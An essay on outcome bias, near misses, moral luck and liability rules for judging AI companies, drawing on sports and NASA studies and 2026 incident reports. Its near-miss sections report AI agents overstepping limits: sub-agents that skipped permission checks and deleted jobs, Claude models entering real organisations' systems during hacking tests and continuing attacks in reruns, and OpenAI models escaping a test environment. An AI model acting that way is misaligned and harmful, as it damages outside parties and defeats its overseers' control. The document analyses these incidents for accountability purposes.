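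The journalists' ratings are partly defensible, since a match rating may be meant to record what a player contributed, and a lucky goal still counts. Extra playing time is harder to justify, because it is a decision about future matches, and a lucky shot is almost no help in predicting how a player will perform in them. According to University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked, the effect was stronger when the goal was critical to the match and when the player was up and coming. The stronger effect for up-and-coming players could be partly sensible, as people have more to learn about a newcomer. Page argues that if the bias exists in football, where players' actions get intense scrutiny and data are plentiful, it is probably pervasive in workplaces with much less information. AI companies' internal decisions are more like decisions in those workplaces than like those in football.

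### Coaches after one-point games

Close basketball games offer a similar natural experiment, because a team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional coaches were still more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when their team had been expected to lose.

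In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that the study covered more than 20,000 NBA basketball games and that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical winning records over the five games before and the five games after. *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, an article from BYU, the researchers' university, gives a larger gap, with coaches changing their line-ups after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain than either suggests.

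Coaches also responded to their opponents' luck with free throws, unopposed shots that the defending team's coach can hardly influence. If opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, a coach became about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. The effect is tiny, but coaches had no reason to respond at all. BYU reported the researchers' estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

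In their earlier study of American football coaches, Lefgren and colleagues expressed the bias as a small change to Bayes' rule. An unbiased coach uses only the final score to update the odds that the current strategy is the right one. A biased coach also multiplies the updated odds by a factor, λ, after a win and divides them by λ after a loss. This counts the same evidence twice, because the score already shows who won. Suppose a coach begins with even odds, the score is uninformative, and λ is 1.5. The coach's confidence in the strategy would rise to 60% after a one-point win and fall to 40% after a one-point loss. An unbiased coach, for whom λ is 1, would stay at 50% in both cases.

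The football data fit this pattern. Over 5,661 games, the balance between passing and running was more than twice as persistent after a win as after a loss, and coaches revised their attacking plans even when the defence was to blame. *Replication* (2023) found the line-up effect in the NBA again, and evidence of outcome bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. It also found that the bias had weakened over time in some cases.

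In these studies, unlike in most vignettes, people misjudge their own decisions. Lefgren and colleagues describe a similar laboratory experiment by Ratner and Herbst, in which students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. After a bad result, 23% of the students switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% after a good result. A lab that reviews its own releases could make the opposite mistake and keep a poor procedure because nothing has gone wrong yet.

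A weakness of field data is that they don't show what the coaches were thinking. A coach might know that a one-point loss means little and still change the line-up to satisfy an impatient owner. In that case the owner, not the coach, is judging by results, and the coach is responding sensibly to a biased employer, though the team suffers either way.

### Punishing bad luck

In *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) ran an experiment with real money in which participants called principals judged other participants, called agents, and could choose to punish them. The agents' results depended on both effort and luck. The principals could see exactly how much effort each agent had made, so the results gave them no further information about it, but their judgments still varied with the agents' luck.

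Brownback and Kuhn point out that this makes incentives less effective, because an agent who expects to be punished for bad luck and spared after good luck has less reason to make an effort. Brownback and Kuhn also varied who controlled the information about luck. Principals who could have avoided this information did not. Agents who controlled it used the principals' bias to keep their punishments low. AI companies often have similar control over what outsiders learn about their results, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt that they would use it neutrally.

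Judging by results can also change which risks people take. In a model by the economist Loewenfeld, outcome bias can lead principals to reward the action they least want their agents to take, provided that it is the action most likely to pay more. The hasty release described earlier fits this pattern, since it usually just brings the benefits a month sooner. A board that rewarded its executives based on each result would nearly always reward haste, even if every member would have preferred to wait.

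### What reduces the bias

Knowing that decisions should not be judged by their results is not enough to stop people from judging them that way. The seven students who rejected the practice in 1988 did it anyway, as did a class studying decision-making. Direct attempts to correct hindsight bias have also had little success. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group a version of the trial designed to counteract the bias, but that group's judgments did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary trial group.

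Neutral third parties also failed to remove outcome bias in the experiment by Brownback and Kuhn. This finding counts against the idea that outside review will by itself make assessments of AI companies fair. Independence can protect a reviewer from the company's interests, but a reviewer who knows the outcome is exposed to the same bias as everyone else. Hiding the outcome from the reviewer is a separate remedy for that bias.

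Comparing cases seems to reduce outcome bias. When Baron and Hershey showed the same people both versions of a case, nearly half the pairs received equal ratings, though many participants said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The effects for the heart operation were also smaller in that study, with d at 0.53 for physicians and 0.21 for patients, against 1.10 and 0.77 when each person saw one version. Aiyer and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because the studies also had different participants and different methods of calculating the effect. Still, a reviewer could rate a harmful release alongside a similar one that ended well, and then justify any difference in the ratings on grounds other than the outcome.

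Another approach is to draw attention to the decider's reasons before asking for a verdict. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others, who reduced outcome bias by making the decider's intentions more prominent before participants evaluated the decision. Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence that outcome bias in medical judgments is weaker among senior staff and stronger when professional identity is prominent. Baron and Hershey recommend reconstructing a decision that turned out badly from the decider's point of view at the time. This requires a good record of what the decider knew, and the advice should apply equally to decisions that turned out well.

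### From operations and matches to AI companies

None of these studies asked anyone to judge an AI company, so applying their findings to AI releases is an extrapolation. But the bias has appeared among laypeople and professionals, with hypothetical and real stakes, so it probably affects judgments of AI companies too. Its strength in those judgments is much harder to predict.

Participants in the experiments read that an operation had succeeded, and everyone in a stadium sees a goal. A harmless release usually produces only a lack of bad news, and people may give less credit for that than for a visible success. People may also hold firm opinions about a company beforehand. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study by Mackie and Ahn in which good results improved people's view of their own group while bad results did not damage it. A company's admirers might likewise take a harmless release as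 proof of care and blame a disaster on bad luck.

A simple experiment could test directly for outcome bias in judgments of AI releases. Researchers could give all participants the same account of a release, including the estimated risk and the reasons for going ahead, then tell one group that it ended harmlessly, another that it caused serious harm, and a third nothing about the outcome. Comparing how the first and third groups rate the decision would show how much a harmless outcome alone raises the rating.

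## Near misses: failed safeguards that caused no visible harm

A near miss is an event in which a safeguard failed or was absent but no serious harm followed. For example, a burglar alarm might be broken for a year in a house that nobody robs. Near misses are useful for judging AI companies because they are more common than disasters, and each one exposes a fault that an investigator can examine.

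A near miss is reassuring if another safeguard prevented the harm, but alarming if only luck did. For example, if a burglar alarm is broken and nothing is stolen, the locks may have kept a burglar out, or no burglar may have tried the door. The result looks the same either way, so an observer has to find out what prevented the harm.

### How much a near miss should count

Suppose a safeguard fails in 1% of a careful lab's releases and 10% of a reckless lab's, and one failure in ten leads to disaster at both labs. The risk of disaster per release is then 0.1% at the careful lab and 1% at the reckless one, as in the earlier example. A run of 20 releases without a disaster is only 1.2 times as likely at the careful lab as at the reckless one. A run of 20 releases with no known safeguard failures is 6.7 times as likely at the careful lab, provided that outsiders would hear of any failure.

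If a reckless lab's safeguard fails ten times as often as a careful lab's, and failures are equally likely to become disasters at both, then a near miss is ten times as likely at the reckless lab. The same is true of a disaster, so the two are equally strong evidence of recklessness. Even if the careful lab has a better backup, which stops 99% of failures from becoming disasters instead of 90%, a near miss is still about nine times as likely at the reckless lab. An observer who learns of a failed safeguard should therefore think worse of the lab, even though nobody was harmed.

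### Experiments with spacecraft and storms

People often treat near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to assess Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a peer review. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the flaw destroyed the mission.

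Participants rated Chris about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure, even though Chris had made the same choices each time. If anything, the lucky escape should have lowered the rating because, unlike the smooth mission, it proved that the flaw was dangerous.

In another of their experiments, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive through a storm, at a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure. About 75% of those who knew the rover had come through such conditions unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without that information. Both groups accepted the 40% figure, although the earlier safe crossings might be a good reason to doubt it. The group that knew about them was more comfortable with the risk.

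Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. They used scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened, for instance because a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, took more precautions.

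A company can often describe the same event either as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost happened. It does the first by announcing that it has found no evidence of misuse, and the second by announcing that thousands of people could have got past its filters. Both announcements might be true, but the experiments suggest that they would leave readers with very different ideas of the risk.

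### Challenger's seals and Columbia's foam

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how near misses can change an organisation's standards. She coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept a departure from what they once expected because nothing terrible follows it.

Each joint in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers assumed that the gas would not damage them. After the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. They concluded that the ring had a safety margin and that the backup would hold, and NASA kept flying. Later flights brought worse damage, and each time the engineers found reasons to consider it acceptable. In 1985 a primary ring failed to seal and the gas reached the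 backup. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight that followed.

NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring. Feynman objected, comparing the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers never meant the beam to crack, so the crack is a sign that they misunderstood something and that there is no safety factor.

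The damage was also more common on cold flights. Feynman's commission found it on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The people discussing the launch had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the link to temperature. Challenger took off the next morning at about 36°F.

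Vaughan found that most of those involved were following the rules, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to judge by process. They held the required reviews and documented why they accepted each risk, so a reviewer who checked only the form of these decisions would have passed nearly all of them. To judge their substance, the reviewer would have had to ask whether the engineers could explain the damage, and whether they would have accepted so much of it before the first flight.

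In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punctured its left wing. The Shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA's requirements prohibited such debris, but after years of safe landings managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. NASA continued to launch shuttles after foam struck a booster two flights before Columbia's last.

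### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

Anthropic disclosed a near miss in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

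A setting meant only for internal use caused the failure. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the failure produced no alarms. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the failure, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

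In its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August it revised that February rating to "low". It also raised its rating for harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but not because of the classifier gap. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers only that second rating.

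Someone judging by outcomes would see 133 million exchanges with no known victim and give Anthropic the same mark as if the classifiers had been running. They would also find the revised rating puzzling, since no known harm had resulted.

Someone who judges by process would ask why a critical safeguard could be off for eleven months without anyone noticing. The ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a gap that also disabled its own logging "not a minor incident regardless of outcome". A routine check, such as sending a harmless test message that the classifiers should block, would probably have exposed the problem within days.

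The February rating needs a separate judgment. Anthropic did not know about the gap when it gave the "very low" rating, and it should not be blamed for missing something it could not have foreseen. But the company now acknowledges that its assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It knew that tens of thousands of contractors were using its models on those platforms, so it could have included them in its checks. Leaving them out was a flaw in the February process, regardless of what anyone did with the access.

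Anthropic revised the rating because of a fact that was already true in February, even though the known outcome was harmless, so the revision was not hindsight bias. However, the commentator thezvi complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether raising the rating one step was enough.

### How strong is "no misuse found"?

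Anthropic's search is better evidence than an ordinary clean record, which may only mean that nobody looked. Its strength depends on how likely the search was to catch a real attempt. Finding nothing cuts the odds that someone made a serious attempt to a tenth of what they were if the search would have caught nine attempts in ten, but only to half if it would have caught one in two.

The number of exchanges matters much less than whether any of the 50,000 people wanted to build a weapon. Even if the search missed nothing, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 6 in 100,000 such contractors would misuse this kind of access, and one capable person could be enough to cause harm.

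The search could also have missed dangerous transcripts because it covered only those that Anthropic had kept, as ai.rud.is notes, and relied on a model to pick out the dangerous ones. Red-teaming is a larger concern because an attacker's dangerous requests would have looked like ordinary work in that role. The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic says that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Finding nothing bad in a random sample of 30 from 378 transcripts is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 bad ones in the full set, and a sample of that size would miss a single bad one 92% of the time.

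Anthropic also argues that the gap did little harm because most of the conversations were short, and it believes that real progress towards a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained help. thezvi doubts this, because an attacker stuck on one specific problem might need only one good answer. Searching transcripts cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how people make weapons.

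Serious misuse still seems unlikely, mostly because very few people attempt such attacks, though the search would also probably have found a clumsy one. The pages of Anthropic's account that have drawn comment do not identify a second barrier that would have stopped a determined contractor, so the absence of visible harm seems due more to luck than to the safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It already knew of another issue on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had not detected it on its own.

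In another incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent a task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of running jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The incident was discovered only because it did damage, and the missing safeguards might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer.

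### Test environments left open to the internet

A search for near misses can overlook incidents outside its coverage, as Anthropic found in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to check its own tests of hacking ability, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target inside a simulation.

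Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, across three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

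The three incidents were not pure near misses, because the models entered real systems and in one case extracted several hundred rows of data. But the harm was small compared with what such access can lead to, and it went unnoticed until someone looked for it, about three months after the earliest incident in April. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic had called its review proactive, which is partly fair, but a rival's disclosure had prompted it.

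The first search also missed an incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that the AI agent it had used to pick out relevant transcripts had overlooked a set with internet access. Staff discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Among them was a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

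The wider search is better evidence that the list is complete, particularly because it found the known cases again. Anyone who trusted the first result would have been wrong within weeks. The same caution applies to the search of contractor transcripts, which also relied on a model to choose what people would read.

In one of these incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In July, Anthropic listed this among the facts that gave it "cautious optimism". Its researchers later restarted the model from points in the same transcript to test whether it had stopped by luck, a kind of test NASA could never run on a Shuttle flight. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

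The company also withdrew its July explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. That explanation put most of the fault in the test set-up, where it was easier to fix. The company now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. In one case, making the evidence clearer did little to change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

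The test set-up was also at fault. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A security drive that began in April had failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic has since added monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it asks partners to verify before each test that the environment is sealed. Someone judging the process could have objected to the single layer in March, before anyone knew of an incident.

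### OpenAI's earlier warnings

The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents both began in tests of hacking ability, and both followed earlier lapses that had caused no known harm. But OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's found a connection that was already open.

The companies also differed in what they knew. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Casar's account of the same period is narrower, and says that a team observed unauthorised communication between models and did not escalate it. On either account, somebody at OpenAI saw a warning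 about six weeks before the breach, whereas Anthropic's staff seem not to have seen theirs.

OpenAI's case is therefore closer to Challenger's, though it is not clear that its staff had come to regard escapes as normal. They may instead have failed to understand what they were seeing, which would call for better escalation rules more than a change of standards. There is little independent evidence on this point. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, analysed the breach at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

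### Confidential reporting in aviation

Airlines learned the danger of not sharing near misses in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same terrain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over handling the reports. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts, often retired pilots and controllers, may call back with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details, add the report to a public database and alert the authorities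 to urgent hazards.

The FAA encourages people to report near misses by generally waiving fines and suspensions for unintentional violations if they file a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Candour can also hurt AI companies, since a company that searches hard for failures and publishes them can look worse than one that doesn't search.

The system has collected around two million reports, far more than the number of accidents available to study. The reports are good for discovering hazards, such as a confusing chart or two flights with similar call signs, but not for measuring how common they are. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports could mean more danger or more willingness to report it. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft and their warning equipment have also improved, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gain in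 safety came from reporting.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether American airlines learned from near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. If an AI lab's safety classifier has been off for eleven months, with no alarm and no known victim, that is the kind of near miss that airlines failed to learn from.

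## Moral luck and liability: when results should count

If two AI companies skip the same safety test and only one of them causes deaths, most people will feel that it deserves far more blame. Most participants in the repeated heart-operation experiment also believed that results should count. Much of moral philosophy and law supports this view, so it may not be a mere bias.

### Two drivers with bad brakes

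In the 1970s the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel argued that people routinely praise and blame each other for things that depend on luck. Williams called this moral luck, and expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives a typical case in which two ordinarily conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and the brakes fail in both cars. One driver has an empty road ahead, while the other hits and kills a child.

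Both drivers made the same mistake, and neither controlled where the child was. According to what philosophers call the Control Principle, people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that they controlled it. The principle explains why people don't blame a woman for stepping on their toes once they learn that someone pushed her. It also implies that the two drivers are equally to blame, yet hardly anyone reacts that way. American law also gives weight to results, punishing a murderer more severely than a gunman who missed because his intended victim happened to trip.

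The strongest argument against ignoring results is that it does not remove luck from the judgment. Nagel pointed out that circumstances are also a matter of luck. Someone who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany might have led an exemplary life if his employer had transferred him to Argentina in 1929. Character depends on luck too, since nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. Anyone who applies the Control Principle consistently must discount all of this, and what remains to judge shrinks "to an extensionless point".

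A company's process also depends on luck. A lab with no close rival can spend another month on tests, while an equally conscientious lab under pressure may feel it can't. Someone who dismisses a disaster as bad luck but praises the unhurried lab for its process has to explain why they discount luck in outcomes but not in circumstances.

Williams added that people feel differently about harm they have caused, even when they were not at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel a regret that no bystander shares. If he shrugged and said, correctly, that he had done nothing wrong, others would think something was missing in him.

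Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. The painter cannot foresee whether he will succeed. Williams thought that only success could justify his choice, and that even success might not justify it to his family. A company that accepts a risk of disaster for great future benefits makes a similar bet, and strangers bear much of the risk.

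### Blame, debts and evidence

The drivers' case raises three separate questions: how blameworthy each driver is, what each owes the victims, and what others can learn about each from the accident. Philosophers who deny that luck affects blame can still accept that it affects what people owe and what others can learn about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Zimmerman's reply that the driver who killed the child is responsible for more, namely a death, but is not more blameworthy than the other driver. This could mean going easier on him, but it could equally mean that the other driver deserves more blame than he usually gets, since an empty road doesn't excuse neglecting his brakes.

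The drivers owe different things. One owes the child's family an apology and whatever help he can give, while the other has nobody to compensate. Such debts can arise without any blame, as when a guest accidentally breaks a vase and offers to replace it. In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, the philosopher Susan Wolf accepts that equally negligent drivers are equally blameworthy, but she thinks a decent person takes responsibility for the harm without calculating how much of it was bad luck. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2014), Williams agreed that luck cannot affect moral assessment in the strict sense, but held that a broader ethical assessment can take luck into account and matters more.

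The accident may also be evidence of neglect, as a patient's death can be, but once onlookers know that both drivers skipped the same check, they learn nothing more about either driver from the accident. People may think the unlucky driver is worse partly because, in ordinary life, they rarely know how careful someone was and have to infer it from the harm. They may keep doing this in imaginary cases, even when the description already states how careful each driver was.

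These replies do not answer Nagel's larger worry about luck in circumstances and character, and 1000-Word Philosophy finds none of the proposed solutions entirely satisfactory. But a reviewer only has to judge whether a lab's executives chose well given their options and information, including any pressure from a rival, not what they ultimately deserve. For that purpose, the view that luck does not affect blame is the stronger position.

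### Negligence and the Hand formula

Judges and legislators have given different answers about how much results should count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter punishment merely because the harm he intended did not happen. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes. Compensation is mostly a matter for civil law, which usually applies a negligence rule. Under that rule, people who cause harm must pay for it if they took less than reasonable care.

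In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution removes only part of the risk, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

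The hasty release described earlier carried a 2% chance of grave harm, which another month of work would have cut to 0.2%. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the extra month would reduce the expected cost by 1.8% of that, or $180 million. By this test, releasing at once is negligent if the delay would cost the company $50 million, but not if it would cost $300 million, even if disaster follows.

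The formula judges the process and substance of a decision by what the decider could have known, rather than by its results. It is only as good as the estimate of P. A company that believed the month would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would value the month at $10 million and go ahead. A court would then have to decide whether that belief was reasonable, and in hindsight it would be tempted to think the danger had been obvious.

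Results still determine whether a negligent person owes compensation. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who are distracted for the same moment. Fate injures a motorcyclist and owes millions, while Fortune hits nobody and owes nothing. This difference makes more sense if the money is a debt to the motorcyclist, who would otherwise bear the whole loss from someone else's mistake. It would be grossly unfair if the money were a punishment for carelessness.

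### The business judgment rule

Courts come closest to judging by process alone when shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that lost money. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was in the company's interests. Unless the shareholders rebut this presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. Courts defer in this way because judges are not business experts, and because directors who had to pay for every failed venture would avoid worthwhile risks.

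The rule gives little protection to directors who skip the procedure, even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union approved the company's sale at $55 a share, well above the market price of about $38. But the directors decided in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without a valuation study. Delaware's supreme court found them grossly negligent. The state legislature soon allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.

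The same leniency should not extend to an AI company whose model harms the public. Shareholders choose to invest, profit when risks pay off and can spread their money over many companies. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic that began with a misused model never agreed to the risk and may have gained nothing from it. The rule is a useful precedent for reviewing how a board decided, but it does little to justify leaving outsiders without compensation.

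### Strict liability and choices that courts cannot see

Under strict liability, whoever carries out an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts apply it to activities such as blasting with explosives, which remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell gave a reason for the rule in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that doesn't depend on blame, even though the rule looks like outcome bias turned into law.

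A court can check whether a driver was speeding, but it can hardly judge whether the driver should have made fewer trips. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they cause, so they have no financial reason to count those accidents as a cost of driving. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they have a reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

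Suppose a lab has taken every precaution that the Hand formula requires, and each release still carries a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million per release. If a minor new model would be worth $6 million to the lab and nothing to anyone else, releasing it would do more harm than good on average. Under a negligence rule the lab would release it anyway, because it would not have to pay for a disaster. Under strict liability the lab would hold the model back, because it would expect to pay $10 million in damages.

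The same reasoning applies to other choices that leave little evidence, such as how hard a team looked for dangers nobody had asked it to test for. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to want its risk estimates to be accurate. Under negligence, a low estimate can help excuse a release that goes wrong, whereas under strict liability the company pays the same whatever it believed.

The argument has limits. Strict liability gives potential victims less reason to protect themselves, such as by fixing their software. It can also discourage valuable releases, because a lab would pay for all the harm but capture only part of the benefit. If the minor model in the example also brought $20 million of benefits to people outside the lab, it would be worth releasing, but the lab would still hold it back.

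| Rule | Sound decision, harm follows | Unsound decision, harm follows | Unsound decision, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Company pays nothing | Company pays | Company pays nothing |
| Strict liability | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays nothing |
| Business judgment rule | Directors pay nothing | Directors may pay if their procedure was grossly careless | Directors pay nothing |

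The last column is the case Otto calls dumb luck, which none of the three rules covers. Anthropic's contractor platforms went eleven months without a working biological-weapons filter, but there was no known victim, so nobody could sue. Traffic police fine speeding drivers even if they have not hit anyone. An AI regulator would likewise need penalties for breaking safety requirements that apply whether or not harm results.

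### Weil's proposal for AI developers

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be strictly liable for the harms their models cause. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he praised the bill as a first step but said it fell short because it did not impose strict liability. He developed the proposal in a longer article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

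Weil's main concern is what he calls uninsurable risk, the risk of a disaster so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does little to prevent such a disaster. After a smaller accident caused by the same kind of failure, Weil would make the developer pay for the victims' losses plus punitive damages, an extra sum reflecting the larger disaster it had risked. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would award them without either.

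Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 million accident with the same cause. To make the developer bear the full expected cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million whenever the smaller accident happened, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. The developer would then have a reason to fix the common cause before release.

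This uses a small result as a proxy for a large one, so like the proxies discussed earlier, it works only if the two share causes. The court would also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been at the time of release. That estimate would have to come from the developer's tests, records and reasoning rather than from the accident, so even a scheme that bases liability on results depends on evidence about the process.

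The punitive damages required can also be impractically large. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, they would have to be $100 billion. Even the $1 billion award is 20 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional.

### Disasters too large to pay for

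For catastrophes themselves, a company's limited assets seriously weaken the deterrent effect of liability. A company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, even if it causes $10 trillion of damage. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1%, society's expected loss is $10 billion but the company's is at most $500 million. The company would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth ten times its cost.

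Weil's partial answer is to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer would want to examine a lab's safeguards before setting a price, so liability for results would lead to a review of the process in advance. But insurers have limited assets too, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a premium.

Another objection is that payment comes too late, since money can't bring back the dead and there might be no working court to award it after the worst disasters. Supporters reply that the threat of having to pay influences developers before any harm occurs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says in a summary of its model bill that strict liability gives developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release".

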